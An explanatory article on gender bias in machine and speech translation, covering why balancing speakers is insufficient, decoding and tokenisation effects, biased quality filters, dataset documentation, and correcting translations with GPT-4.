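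Fine-tuning a translation system on a small gender-balanced set has worked better than trying to balance all the training data. Saunders and Byrne's *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem* reports strong and consistent improvements from fine-tuning existing systems on a small number of trusted, gender-balanced examples. Tomalin and colleagues used the same approach after their attempts to balance the full training data had failed. Their system was far less biased on the gender measures and translated as well as the best systems of the time.

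## How a model chooses a gender

A text translation system has to guess between the Italian "nata" and "nato" for "I was born in Mumbai", and no amount of training on other people's sentences can supply the writer's gender. Suppose the system produces the feminine form with probability *p*, whoever wrote the sentence. It then gets the gender right for a share *p* of the women and 1 − *p* of the men. With equal numbers of women and men, its average accuracy is

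½ × *p* + ½ × (1 − *p*) = ½

The value of *p* cancels out, so the average is always 50%.

| How often the system uses the feminine | Women correct | Men correct | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| 30% of the time | 30% | 70% | 50% |
| 50% of the time | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always | 100% | 0% | 50% |

Balancing the training data can move a system from one row to another. Going from 30% to 50% would help women, who would no longer be the subject of most errors, but the system would get one more man wrong for each additional woman it got right. The text translation model that Gaido and colleagues tested averaged 52% on such sentences in Italian, so it was already about as accurate as it could be without the missing information.

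A system can do better only if its input contains a clue, such as a pronoun, a voice or a gender tag. Even then, equal numbers of women and men in the training data don't guarantee that the system will use the clue.

### How a 70% share becomes 100%

A translation system writes a sentence piece by piece, giving each possible next word a probability. After "Sono", it might give "nato" 70% and "nata" 30%, matching their shares in the training data. The output depends on how the system picks a word. Sampling draws at random according to the probabilities, so about 30 of every 100 translations would use "nata". Greedy search always takes the most likely word, so all 100 would use "nato". Beam search, a common method in translation, keeps several partial translations and looks for the one with the highest overall probability. In a simple case like this, it gives the same result as greedy search.

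Under such a rule, raising the feminine share from 30% to 49% doesn't change any translations, while raising it to 51% makes every speaker feminine. Real sentences switch at different points because some words are more strongly associated with one gender than others are. The table shows five invented sentences that are equally common in a corpus, with an average feminine share of 30%. To balance the corpus, each feminine example is counted 2⅓ times.

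| Sentence | Feminine share | Likelier form | Feminine share after balancing | Likelier form after balancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I am an engineer" | 5% | Masculine | 11% | Masculine |
| "I was elected" | 15% | Masculine | 29% | Masculine |
| "I was born in Milan" | 25% | Masculine | 44% | Masculine |
| "I was worried" | 35% | Masculine | 56% | Feminine |
| "I am a nurse" | 70% | Feminine | 84% | Feminine |

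After balancing, the system correctly uses the feminine for worried women, but it also uses the feminine for every worried man. It still uses the masculine for female engineers. It now uses the feminine in two out of five sentences, up from one in five, even though the weighted corpus is exactly half feminine.

*Decoding and Diversity in Machine Translation* (Roberts, Liang and colleagues, 2020) compared sampling with beam search for German-to-English translation. With sampling, the system reproduced 35% of the uses of "she" in the human translations and 33% of those of "her". With beam search, it reproduced 4% and 2%. Beam search also replaced feminine pronouns with masculine ones more often than sampling did, and never did the reverse.

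Those figures probably exaggerate the effect. Beam search improves translations so much that, to compare the two methods at the same BLEU score, the researchers trained the beam-search model for only a third of one pass through the data. That may not have been enough for it to learn to use feminine pronouns well.

A comparison of fully trained models is more convincing. The more strictly the system kept to the most likely words, the more its pronouns favoured whichever gender was more common in the training data. That was the masculine in English but the feminine in German, where "sie" can mean "she", "they" or "you" and is therefore more common than "er" (he). So search has no masculine bias of its own, and equal numbers of each gender in the training data would remove its overall shift towards the masculine. Search would still favour the more common gender for each particular word or phrase.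 Developers can't simply switch to sampling, because search raised the fully trained model's BLEU score by 14 points.

*To Diverge or Not to Diverge* (2024) found a related effect in sentence structure. Beam search followed the structure of the source sentence more often than sampling did, and the difference was largest where sampling followed it about 40–50% of the time. If gender behaves similarly, the choice between beam search and sampling matters most when the data are nearly balanced.

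Changing the search can also reduce the bias without changing the data. In *First the Worst*, Saunders, Sallis and Byrne (2021) made beam search keep more candidates that differed in gender, then reranked them using gender clues from the source sentence. This greatly improved accuracy on WinoMT for three language pairs, without retraining. The systems could evidently produce the correct form but had ranked it too low. This reranking needs a gender clue in the source, so it can't help with "I was born in Mumbai".

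### How rare forms become rarer

*Machine Translationese* (Vanmassenhove, Shterionov and Gwilliam, 2021) measured amplification by having systems translate the Europarl sentences they were trained on. This was an easy test, because the systems had already seen every sentence with its correct translation. The table gives counts for two singular forms of the French word for "president".

| | "président" | "présidente" | Masculine uses per feminine use |
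|---|---|---|---|
| Original French text | 93,774 | 1,490 | 63 |
| Phrase-based statistical system | 99,367 | 496 | 200 |
| Older neural system (LSTM) | 95,272 | 291 | 327 |
| Transformer | 92,946 | 617 | 151 |

Even the Transformer, the most accurate of the three, lost more than half of the feminine uses, while the masculine count barely changed. The systems' output was less varied than the original on all nine of the researchers' measures of vocabulary and word forms. *Lost in Translation*, a 2019 study, had reached a similar conclusion about vocabulary.

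The researchers chose "president" as an illustration, and its feminine form was very rare to begin with. The counts show what happens to a rare form, but not what would happen if both forms were equally common.

A model's probabilities can also be more skewed than its data before any search takes place. In *Analyzing Gender Translation Errors to Identify Information Flows*, Wisniewski, Zhu and colleagues (2022) studied French sentences such as "la boulangère a terminé son travail" ("the baker has finished her work"). French "son" doesn't show whether the baker is a woman, so a system has to use the article and noun to choose between "his" and "her". In the English training text, "his" was twice as common as "her". A language model trained on that text, with no access to the French, typically gave "his" about seven times the probability of "her" after phrases like "The baker has finished".

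Some of that difference may be accurate. The two-to-one ratio covers every use of the words, and "his" may have been even more common in sentences about people's work. But the translation model also had the French text, and it still gave "his" an average probability of 28% and "her" 22% when both the French article and noun were feminine.

Wisniewski and colleagues trained probes to identify the baker's gender from the model's internal representations of the other French words. In the encoder's last layer, the probes were right 88% of the time on average. A model can therefore represent a person's gender correctly and still choose the wrong pronoun.

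### Two kinds of system, one corpus

In their 2021 survey, Savoldi and colleagues quote a warning that "data alone rarely constrain a model sufficiently". *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* provides a good test of this because its two kinds of speech translation system learned from the same TED talks. One is a Transformer that translates into several languages. The other is a set of Conformers, which process audio differently and each translate into one language.

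The researchers looked at words that refer to the speaker, such as "diventata" or "diventato" for "become". For each pair, they calculated how common the masculine form was in the training data and how likely the model was to use it:

masculine prevalence = masculine uses ÷ (masculine uses + feminine uses)

masculine preference = *P*(masculine) ÷ (*P*(masculine) + *P*(feminine))

The researchers calculated preference twice. The first time, the system worked normally. An encoder converted the audio into numbers, and a decoder wrote the translation from those numbers and the words it had already produced. The second time, they replaced the encoder's output with zeros, leaving the decoder with only what it had learned about the target language, known as the internal language model.

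In one Italian example, a woman says she has "become" something. The masculine form, "diventato", made up 57% of the uses in the training data, but without the audio the Transformer's preference for the masculine was 85%. With the audio, its preference for the feminine "diventata" was 99%. The table gives the results across Spanish, French and Italian.

| | Transformer | Conformers |
|---|---|---|
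| Masculine prevalence in the training data | 0.68–0.71 | 0.68–0.72 |
| Masculine preference without audio | 0.74–0.81 | 0.63–0.64 |
| Correlation between preferences with and without audio | 0.38–0.47 | 0.62–0.65 |
| Accuracy on women's forms | 77–81% | 39–50% |
| Accuracy on men's forms | 91–94% | 73–77% |

The Transformer's decoder exaggerated the masculine skew in the data, while the Conformers' decoders slightly reduced it. Yet the Transformer was far more accurate for women, because its output depended less on the decoder's tendencies and the audio could override them.

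The models also didn't simply use the more common form of each word. Between 86% and 92% of the Transformer's feminine outputs were the rarer form in the training data. These percentages are high largely because the masculine form was more common for about nine in ten of the words tested, so almost any feminine output had to be the rarer form. The Conformers' figures were similar (84–89%) even though they got the gender wrong for far more women, so this result doesn't explain the difference between the systems.

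### What the systems take from a voice

To find out which sounds mattered, the researchers masked small parts of each recording and measured how the probabilities of the two forms changed. Masking the most influential 1–20% of the recording reversed the gender in 37–47% of cases, and they focused on those cases.

The most influential English word was "I" in 36–46% of the Transformer's reversed cases, but in only 12–17% of the Conformers'. The sound of "I" carries information about the speaker's gender that the written word lacks. The Transformer seems to have learned to connect a word like "become" with "I" and to take the gender from the speaker's voice at "I". A text system can do something similar with "she".

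The models relied more on formants than on pitch. Formants are the resonances that distinguish one vowel from another, and they also tend to differ between women's and men's voices. Pitch may still have contributed, since nearly every reversal involved masking some of the pitch range.

Masking reversed 52–67% of the Transformer's feminine choices but only 19–25% of its masculine ones. The model apparently relied less on the audio when it chose the masculine, as one would expect of a default.

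### What the comparison leaves open

The two kinds of system learned from the same unbalanced talks, yet their accuracy for women differed by 28 to 41 points, so the share of women speakers can't explain the difference. The design of the encoder may not explain it either, because the Transformer also learned several target languages at once, which may have made the link between voice and gender easier to learn.

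Another study supports this second explanation. In *On the Dynamics of Gender Learning in Speech Translation*, Savoldi, Gaido and colleagues (2022) trained Transformers on the same collection of talks, but for one language pair at a time. Even the better ones got only about 50–57% of women's first-person forms right. These systems differed from the multilingual one in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

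Multilingual training doesn't always help, though. In work by Costa-jussà and colleagues, described in the 2021 survey, multilingual text systems that shared one encoder and decoder among all languages kept less information about gender than systems with a separate encoder and decoder for each language. This put feminine forms at a disadvantage.

*Voice, Bias, and Coreference* concludes that rebalancing the training data alone "may prove insufficient". The researchers inferred this without retraining either kind of system on balanced data. Balancing might help the Conformers more than the Transformer, since the Conformers' output follows the decoder's tendencies more closely.

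### Newer systems that lose the speaker's gender

Many newer speech translation systems join a speech encoder to an existing text translation model. An adapter between the two compresses the speech and converts it into a representation the text model can use. *Different Speech Translation Models Encode and Translate Speaker Gender Differently* (Fucci, Gaido and colleagues, 2025) tests whether information about the speaker's gender remains after this conversion. It compares two such systems, ZeroSwot and SeamlessM4T, with the multilingual Transformer from *Voice, Bias, and Coreference*.

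Probes were trained to identify the speaker's gender from the representations that each system passes on for translation. The table shows averages for Spanish, French and Italian. COMET is an automatic measure of translation quality.

| | Transformer | ZeroSwot | SeamlessM4T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe's F1 score (out of 100) | 95 | 61 | 54 |
| Accuracy on women's forms | 79% | 51% | 14% |
| Accuracy on men's forms | 92% | 75% | 90% |
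| Accuracy on all forms | 86% | 63% | 53% |
| COMET score | 74.8 | 83.9 | 80.4 |

The two newer systems translated better overall but misgendered women much more often. SeamlessM4T's accuracy of 53% is close to the 50% that a system would get with no information about the speaker's gender. Unless the model preserved more information from the voice, balancing the genders of the speakers in its training data could do little except shift errors from women to men.

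Much of the information about the speaker's gender disappeared in the adapter. Before the adapter, the probe's score was 90 for ZeroSwot and 68 for SeamlessM4T. ZeroSwot's training may explain the loss, because it rewards the system for matching its representation of speech to that of the written text, and the words "I was born" are written the same way whoever says them.

Across the three systems and three languages, the probe's scores almost perfectly predicted gender accuracy (R² = 0.99). However, this result is weaker than it looks because it rests on only nine data points in three clusters. The systems also differ in their training data, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of design. The drop in probe scores across the adapter within each system is stronger evidence of where gender information is lost.

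Even the Transformer didn't always use the information it had about a speaker's gender. Across the three languages, the probe correctly identified a woman but the system used the masculine in 104 cases, compared with only 10 in which the probe correctly identified a man but the system used the feminine. One woman described herself as "a researcher, a professor and a new parent", and the Italian translation made her a "ricercatrice" (feminine) and then a "professore" (masculine). Her voice was the same throughout, so the word "professor" itself seems to have outweighed it.

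Fucci and colleagues don't recommend that systems infer gender from voices, but a system that doesn't use the voice needs another source of information about the speaker's gender.

### Splitting words into pieces

Most translation systems break less common words into smaller pieces. Feminine forms are often rarer and longer than masculine ones, so a system may need several pieces to produce a feminine noun but only one for the masculine.

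In 2022, Savoldi and colleagues tested this by training two versions of each system on the same talks, one that produced translations in word pieces and one that produced them letter by letter.

| | Women's and other feminine forms, pieces | Women's and other feminine forms, letters | BLEU, pieces | BLEU, letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 49% | 59% | 27.4 | 27.2 |
| French | 52% | 64% | 24.0 | 23.5 |
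| Italian | 50% | 53% | 20.4 | 19.1 |

Accuracy on feminine forms rose by 3 to 12 points without any change to the speakers, at a small cost in general quality.

*Exploring the Impact of Training Data Distribution and Subword Tokenization* (Eluz, Limisiewicz and colleagues, 2023) came to a different conclusion about text translation into German, Spanish and Hebrew. Systems did split feminine occupation nouns into more pieces than masculine ones, but the number of pieces had no significant effect on accuracy once the analysis accounted for how often each form appeared in the data. Rare words get split more and are harder to translate correctly, so rarity could explain both the splitting and the errors. The analysis covered only 40 occupations, which may be too few to reveal a small effect.

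The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Eluz and colleagues studied only nouns, while the speech study also included verbs and adjectives. In French, the speech systems' accuracy on feminine nouns was about 40% with either method. Letter-by-letter translation may help a system form feminine endings but do little to weaken its association between an occupation and men.

### Learning the feminine late

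Savoldi and colleagues also tested their systems after every pass through the training data. The systems had largely learned masculine forms after 15% of the training, with accuracy between 70% and 80%. They learned feminine forms later, and their accuracy on these forms rose and fell sharply during training. In the Italian letter-by-letter system, accuracy on women's first-person forms was 11% after nine passes and 60% after 36.

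General quality levelled off much earlier. Developers usually stop training when a general measure of error stops improving, but in this study accuracy on feminine forms was often still rising at that point, especially in the letter-by-letter systems. The researchers measured that error on talks split equally between women and men, but this balance didn't prevent the early stop. They didn't train long enough to find out how much more accurate the feminine forms would have become.

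More training doesn't always improve the translation of a particular word. One test sentence describes a sister who became "a young mother, and a master at getting things done". Early in training, a Spanish system that used word pieces correctly translated "a master" as "una maestra". Later it switched to the masculine "un maestro", and finally to "un amo" and "un dueño", also masculine, even though "sister", "she" and "mother" all show that the person is a woman.

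Wisniewski and colleagues suggest a reason the feminine is harder to learn. If a system already predicts "his" correctly without using the French, masculine sentences do little to teach it the connection between the French noun and the English pronoun. Feminine sentences produce larger corrections but are less common.

### Does the masculine default still come from the data?

A supporter of balancing could accept all of this and still argue that models default to the masculine because their training data are mostly masculine. Good evidence supports that view. Roberts and colleagues found that search favoured whichever gender was more common, including the feminine in German. Eluz and colleagues found that the frequency of a form predicted its accuracy better than the number of pieces it was split into. In a sample of the German data their systems learned from, masculine occupation nouns were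 nearly ten times as common as feminine ones. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* also accepts that the masculine skew in the data clearly influences the models.

The explanation from Wisniewski and colleagues supports the same conclusion. If "his" and "her" were equally common, always guessing "his" would fail half the time, so training would more strongly favor using the French. They didn't test equal frequencies, but they did train a system with an extra penalty for choosing the wrong pronoun. Its accuracy on sentences with a feminine article rose by only two to three points, to about 35%. A larger change in the data might improve accuracy more.

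Eluz and colleagues tested the effect of balance more directly by fine-tuning their systems on equal numbers of simple sentences of the form "He is the doctor" and "She is the doctor". In the version shown here, they also added the occupation nouns to the system's vocabulary so that it wouldn't split them. The gaps are differences in F1 scores on WinoMT, in points.

| | Gap between men and women, before | After | Gap between stereotypical and counter-stereotypical roles, before | After |
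|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 9.6 | 1.1 | 12.5 | 21.7 |
| Spanish | 16.4 | 14.0 | 16.7 | 18.2 |
| Hebrew | 12.3 | 10.4 | 40.4 | 40.7 |

In German, the gap between men and women almost disappeared, and most of that improvement came from the balanced sentences rather than the new vocabulary. This strongly supports the view that the frequency of feminine forms matters, even though the fine-tuning used occupations from the test itself. But the stereotype gap grew in all three languages, by nine points in German. The researchers adjusted only the layer that represents individual words, so the rest of the system may have kept its old associations between gender and occupation.

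A weaker masculine default isn't enough to get speakers' own forms right. The Conformers' masculine preference without audio was lower than the Transformer's, yet they got at least half of women's forms wrong. Even if balancing removed the masculine default completely, a system that ignored the speaker's voice would get only about 50% of women's forms right. The Transformer did much better than that, even though men did most of the speaking in the talks it was trained on.

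## Examining and documenting the data

In their survey, Savoldi and colleagues warn that balancing speakers does not ensure fairer translations, then call for "careful data curation", which means examining a dataset and deciding what belongs in it before training a system. They want "pragmatically and socially informed analyses" to guide this work. Pragmatics is the study of what people convey beyond the literal meaning of their words. They don't set out a procedure, but they cite three studies of English or Swedish text as examples of analysis, and Gaido and colleagues' labelling of TED speakers as an example of annotation. The three studies show ways to find biased text, but none tested whether finding it improves translations.

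### Labelling biased sentences

Hitti, Jang and colleagues (2019), in *Proposed Taxonomy for Gender Bias in Text*, divide biased sentences into four types.

| Type | Example | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Gender generalisation | "A programmer must always carry his laptop with him" | A programmer is a man |
| Explicit marking of sex | "Policemen work hard to protect our city" | Police officers are men |
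| Societal stereotype | "Senators need their wives to support them throughout their campaign" | Senators are men, and their wives support them |
| Behavioural stereotype | "All boys are aggressive" | Boys all behave alike |

In English–Italian training data, the sentence about the programmer would probably be paired with "un programmatore", giving the system another example of a male programmer. If a woman wrote it, it would still count towards the women's half of a speaker-balanced corpus.

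Hitti and colleagues searched for gender generalisations in nine books, including scouting handbooks, the Federalist Papers and a beekeeping manual. A program looked for sentences in which a pronoun such as "he" or "her" referred to another expression in the same sentence. It discarded those that named a person or used a gendered word such as "sister". This left 1,627 of the 55,966 sentences. Paid labellers judged 808 of these to be gender generalisations, or 1.4% of the total. The program saved people from reading 97% of the text, but about half of what it selected was irrelevant. It worked less well on film reviews, where most of the sentences it found were about particular actors, directors or characters.

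*Gender Bias in Text: Origin, Taxonomy, and Implications* (Doughman et al., 2021) later added categories such as occupational bias to the list of types. *Gender Bias in Text: Labeled Datasets and Lexicons* (Doughman and Khreich, 2022) then provided labelled sentences and word lists for narrower types, including the generic "he" and the generic "she". A developer could use these lists to search the English side of a translation corpus.

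Word lists are less useful for a sentence like "We shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women". None of its words is offensive, but most listeners would take it to mean that women are less qualified. Sap, Gabriel and colleagues (2019) studied such implications in *Social Bias Frames* by paying people to annotate 44,671 social media posts. The annotators judged whether each post was offensive, whether its writer meant it to be, and whether it had sexual content. If a post targeted a group, they named the group and wrote the implied stereotype in a short sentence.

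An accurate Italian translation of the sentence about hiring would carry the same implication, yet it would pass a test of gender accuracy if its gender endings were correct. It is less clear whether a developer should delete the sentence from the training data. Deleting it would remove a mention of women, and people sometimes need accurate translations of sexist remarks, such as when reporting on them.

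Most of the posts came from joke forums, extremist communities and existing collections of abusive tweets, so the labels may not transfer well to the politer language of parliament. Sap and colleagues also trained GPT-2, a language model far weaker than today's, to do the annotation. It was fairly good at recognising that a post expressed a bias (F1 score of about 80%) but poor at stating the stereotype.

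### Finding the topics linked to each gender

Some bias is visible only across many sentences. A corpus in which women appear mostly in reports about weddings is biased, even if each report is harmless on its own. *Semi-Supervised Topic Modeling for Gender Bias Discovery in English and Swedish* (Devinney, Björklund and Björklund, 2020) looks for such patterns with topic models, which group words by how often they occur in the same documents.

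In a semi-supervised topic model, the researcher chooses some of the words in each group in advance. Suppose one group starts with "she", "woman" and "mother", and another with "he", "man" and "father". If the program then adds "wedding" and "children" to the feminine group and "minister" and "budget" to the masculine one, the corpus associates women with family and men with government. The researcher can then read the documents most closely linked to each group to check that the words mean what they seem to mean.

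Devinney and colleagues later applied topic modelling and a related method to biographies in four languages. Masculine terms were more common than feminine terms and occurred across a wider variety of topics. Non-binary terms were almost absent. Repeating the biographies of women would make feminine terms more common without spreading them over more topics.

Topic models can process far more text than people can label, but they don't show which sentences to change or whether an association is unfair. A link between women and childbirth, for example, needs no correction.

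### Recording the speaker's gender

Gaido and colleagues, most of whom worked at the Italian research institute FBK, used TED profiles to compile pronoun labels for 2,545 talks. FBK's *Annotation of MuST-C talks with speakers' gender information* describes the dataset. The talks are all in English, so the same labels can be used for translation into all 14 languages in the collection.

Gaido and colleagues rejected software that guesses gender from the pitch of a voice. It would have been faster, but its mistakes, which are more common for some groups than for others, would have become part of the training data. Savoldi and colleagues also advise against guessing gender from first names, because this makes assumptions about a person's identity.

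How much such mistakes matter depends on what the labels are used for. The Europarl labels are an estimated 99.88% accurate, which implies about four errors among 3,586 politicians, too few to matter in a count of women and men. But a developer who used the labels as gender tags would train the system on the wrong gender for every sentence by those politicians.

People can also wrongly infer a speaker's gender from text. Someone who says "that's my wife" may be a man or a woman, and Savoldi and colleagues describe an English–Arabic corpus whose annotators marked the gender of such speakers as ambiguous.

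Gaido and colleagues stress that a person's pronouns may not fully describe their gender identity. A person may also change their pronouns after the dataset is published. TED speakers have public profiles, but most people who write product reviews or private messages do not, so a developer who wanted to balance such texts by gender would have to ask the writers for personal information or guess it.

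### Counting gendered words in 55 languages

Researchers can count the gendered words in a text without knowing who wrote it. *The GENDER-GAP Pipeline* (Muller, Alastruey and colleagues, 2023) started with about 30 English nouns for people and relatives, such as "woman", "father" and "person", and had translators produce equivalent lists in the other languages. Its program counts how often the words in each list occur and divides by the total number of words. In "my mother was a nurse", it finds one feminine word, "mother".

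They applied the program to two collections of test sentences, FLORES and NTREX, and to a sample of web pages. FLORES and NTREX contain professional translations from English. The web pages come from Common Crawl, a source of training data for translation systems and language models. The table gives shares calculated from their results, showing feminine words as a proportion of all the feminine and masculine words found.

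| | English | Average across languages |
|---|---|---|
| FLORES (based on Wikipedia) | 65% | 47% |
| NTREX (news) | 45% | 45% |
| Common Crawl (web pages) | 51% | 45% |

These figures are much closer to equal than the 20% that Derner and colleagues found for Spanish in Europarl. Both the corpora and the words counted differ. Derner and colleagues counted words for any role, such as "ministro" and "diputado". The shorter list has words for mothers and fathers but not ministers, so it leaves out many of the roles in which men outnumber women.

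Comparing the same sentences in several languages shows how translation changes the gender balance. The next table converts the researchers' percentages for one part of FLORES into word counts.

| | Feminine words | Masculine words |
|---|---|---|
| English original | 28 | 15 |
| German translation | 25 | 13 |
| French translation | 22 | 24 |
| Italian translation | 21 | 43 |
| Spanish translation | 28 | 54 |

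The Spanish translation has as many feminine words as the English original, but more than three times as many masculine ones, partly because of masculine generics. "Abuelos" can mean "grandfathers" or "grandparents", and the program counts it as both masculine and unspecified. For this reason, Muller and colleagues warn against comparing the scores of different languages. But the difference matters for a translation system, because it learns to produce the Spanish words. A developer who counted only the English side of this text would conclude that it favoured women.

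Translators can also add a gender. In NTREX, an English headline about a shark injuring a "13-year-old" has "niño" (boy) in its Spanish translation. The translator may have learned the child's gender from the rest of the article, but a system trained on separate sentences would have only the masculine Spanish word paired with an English one that doesn't specify gender.

Some of the counts are wrong. Vietnamese "ba" means both "father" and "three", so the program counted a father in a sentence about something that happened three years ago. In the Maltese version of the FLORES sentences, it found about 166 feminine words, six times as many as in English, which suggests that it mistook a common Maltese word for a feminine noun.

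Even a correct count doesn't show how a text portrays people.

| Sentence | Words counted | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| "My mother was a nurse" | 1 feminine | None |
| "A programmer must always carry his laptop with him" | None | Assumes that a programmer is a man |
| "Senators need their wives to support them throughout their campaign" | 1 feminine | Treats women as supporters of male politicians |
| "We shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women" | 1 feminine | Implies that women are less qualified |

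By this measure, the four sentences contain three feminine words and no masculine ones. The program also found no gendered or neutral words for people in nearly 90% of the sentences and web pages it examined. Its counts are most useful for comparing versions of the same corpus, such as those before and after a developer removes some text.

### How quality filters remove feminine translations

Training pairs collected from the web include many bad translations, so developers often score each pair automatically and discard those below a threshold. This scoring, called quality estimation, compares each translation with its source sentence, without using a human reference translation.

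Zaranis, Attanasio and colleagues (2024), in *Watching the Watchers*, tested 11 of these programs for gender bias. They used English sentences that didn't reveal a person's gender, each with two professional translations that differed only in the gender-marked words. Both translations were correct, so they should have received the same score. Most of the programs scored the masculine version higher in most of the languages tested. Most also scored gender-neutral translations lower than gendered ones.

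The differences in score were usually small, but when a threshold is applied, even a small difference can exclude a training pair. If a masculine translation scores 0.805 and the feminine version 0.795, a threshold of 0.8 keeps only the masculine one. With one program, CometKiwi 23 XXL, that threshold would keep 75% of the masculine Italian translations and 63% of the feminine ones.

If *F* is the feminine share of the gendered translations before filtering, the share afterwards is

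0.63 × *F* ÷ (0.63 × *F* + 0.75 × (1 − *F*))

The table applies this formula to the invented parliamentary corpus used earlier to compare 30% with 50% women speakers, and to a corpus with equal numbers of feminine and masculine forms.

| | Feminine share before filtering | Feminine share after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 30% women speakers | 29.7% | 26.2% |
| 50% women speakers | 38.3% | 34.3% |
| Equal numbers of forms | 50.0% | 45.7% |

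Filtering lowers the feminine share in every row, but most of the benefit of balancing the speakers remains. A developer who wanted equal numbers of feminine and masculine forms after filtering would need to start with about 54% feminine forms.

This calculation assumes that a real corpus would lose pairs at the same rates as the test sentences. Zaranis and colleagues didn't train a system on filtered data, and pairs from the web vary much more in quality than professional translations do. When one translation is good and another is bad, gender might hardly affect which one passes the filter. The bias is most likely to matter for sentences such as "I was born in Mumbai", where adding women speakers also helps most.

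A biased quality score does not always make the output more masculine. Zaranis and colleagues also used quality estimation to choose the best of 50 candidate translations. They measured skew as the difference between the numbers of masculine and feminine matches, where zero means no skew. The skew fell slightly, from 45.7 to 43.5, with CometKiwi 23 XXL, but rose to 46.8 with an older version, CometKiwi 22. Both versions improved general translation quality, so a developer looking only at quality would have missed the difference in skew.

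The programs also made mistakes when the English sentence stated the person's gender. CometKiwi 22 failed to give the correct translation the higher score in 11% of cases, and failed 1.7 times as often for women as for men. CometKiwi 23 XXL failed in 7% of cases, slightly less often for women than for men. Developers can run this kind of test on a scoring program before using it as a filter.

### What to publish about a dataset

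Developers can report their findings in a data statement, which describes where the text in a dataset came from, who produced it and who annotated it. A datasheet serves a similar purpose for datasets of any kind. FBK offers data statements for its TED speaker labels and, according to its *MuST-SHE* page, for the test built from the same talks.

A description of the speakers isn't enough to show how the text portrays women. The documentation would also need figures like the ones in this table.

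| What to report | Example | Where the example comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers' gender, and how it was determined | 1,569 talks by men and 725 by women, based on pronouns in public profiles | TED talks |
| Gender of words for people | 541 masculine and 136 feminine | Sample of Spanish Europarl text |
| Gender within each role | Female ministers mentioned a fifth as often as male ones | French–English ParaCrawl |
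| Gender of forms that refer to the speaker | About 70% masculine on average | Translations of TED talks |
| Effect of filtering | 63% of feminine and 75% of masculine translations kept | Italian test sentences |

Most of these figures come from outside researchers or journalists who could examine the data themselves. That is often impossible with newer systems. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* reports that recent speech translation systems and language models that process speech are typically trained on massive datasets that their developers haven't released.

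Developers can publish counts of gendered terms in their training data without releasing the data itself. Muller and colleagues note that the 2023 papers on two large language models, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2, discussed how often such terms occurred in the training text. The researchers recommend that developers report these counts alongside a system's performance scores. Overall counts would still need a breakdown by role or topic to show how the text portrays women and men.

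### Labour and disagreement

Labelling even one type of bias in one language takes a lot of work. Hitti and colleagues collected 6,123 judgments to find 808 gender generalisations, and required labellers to spend at least two minutes on each page of ten sentences. That comes to at least 20 hours for nine books. At the same rate, the two million English sentences in the French–English part of Europarl would take about 730 hours, and 100 million sentences from the web would take more than 36,000 hours.

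A developer can label a sample instead, which is enough to measure common patterns, such as how often "engineer" refers to a woman. A sample is less useful for finding rare but offensive phrases.

People also disagree about what counts as bias. All three labellers agreed on only 637 of the 1,627 sentences selected by Hitti and colleagues, or 39%. Because the final labels were split almost evenly between "generalisation" and "not a generalisation", three people choosing at random would have agreed on about 25%. For each of the other 990 sentences, one different vote could have reversed the label. The researchers checked 108 of the final labels and found that 75% were correct.

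Other studies measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when annotators always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than by chance. Doughman and Khreich report 0.75 for their narrower categories. Sap and colleagues report an average of 0.45 for their questions about offence, intent and implied meaning. Annotators seem to agree more easily on bias that depends on a particular word or grammatical pattern than on bias that depends on interpretation.

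The annotators' backgrounds may affect that interpretation. Sap and colleagues' annotators all lived in the United States or Canada, and 82% were white. People elsewhere might interpret a remark about hiring women differently, which matters for translation corpora because they always involve at least two languages. Savoldi and colleagues urge developers to consider how annotators' viewpoints shape the data. Publishing every annotator's answer, rather than only the majority answer, would let others see where annotators disagreed.

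Language models could do much of the labelling, as GPT-4-turbo did when it counted words for people in Europarl, but they can overlook gender errors. Zaranis and colleagues asked GPT-4o to score translations of sentences where the preceding sentence revealed the person's gender, and it gave translations with the correct and incorrect gender the same score 38% of the time.

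## Changing the translations a system learns from

A system can learn from a recording of a woman saying "I was born in Mumbai" to use the Italian "nata" for women, but only if the translation paired with the recording contains "nata". A human translator who knows who the speaker is will usually write "nata". But human translations are expensive, so developers of large speech translation systems often run the transcripts of their recordings through a text translation system and train on its output.

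Bansal and colleagues at Microsoft built a system this way. They used Microsoft's translation service to translate the transcripts of about 75,000 hours of English speech, or 90 million utterances, into Spanish and Italian. Women spoke 31.8% of the utterances that had a gender label, about the same share as in Europarl and the TED talks. Yet the system got only 10% of women's forms right in Spanish and 9% in Italian, compared with 99% and 97% of men's.

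The translation service had only the transcripts, so it had no information about who was speaking. Suppose it used the feminine for 5% of sentences like "I was born in Mumbai", whether the speaker was a woman or a man. Then 5% of the translations would be feminine whether women made 31.8% of the recordings or 50%. The share could change slightly if women and men talked about different topics and the service used the feminine more often for some of them, such as nursing. The training pairs would also contain almost no link between a woman's voice and a feminine form, however many women spoke.

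A 2020 experiment shows the effect of machine-made translations more directly. Gaido and colleagues first trained their speech system to imitate the word choices of a text translation model, a method called knowledge distillation. After this training, it got 21% of women's forms right in Italian and 27% in French. They then trained it on only the human translations of recordings it had already learned from, and the figures rose to 34% and 32%. The speakers hadn't changed, so they can't explain the improvement, though the extra training may explain some of it.

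### Rewriting the translations

Bansal and colleagues corrected part of their data instead of paying for new translations. They kept only utterances with a first-person pronoun such as "I" or "my", because these are most likely to need a form that agrees with the speaker's gender. That left 19.4% of the data. From this they drew 2 million utterances, split equally between women and men, and had GPT-4 write a feminine and a masculine version of each translation. They told it to change only the words that referred to the speaker, for example changing "ci sono passato" to "ci sono passata" ("I've been through it").

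GPT-4 worked best when the prompt included ten examples with the reasoning spelled out, getting 94% of speakers' gendered forms right in Spanish and 93% in Italian. Without the reasoning, it sometimes changed the gender of other people in the sentence.

The researchers then fine-tuned the original system on the corrected translations, which used feminine forms for women and masculine forms for men. They also included some utterances without first-person pronouns to protect general translation quality.

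| | Spanish, women | Spanish, men | Italian, women | Italian, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 10% | 99% | 9% | 97% |
| After fine-tuning | 87% | 97% | 85% | 96% |

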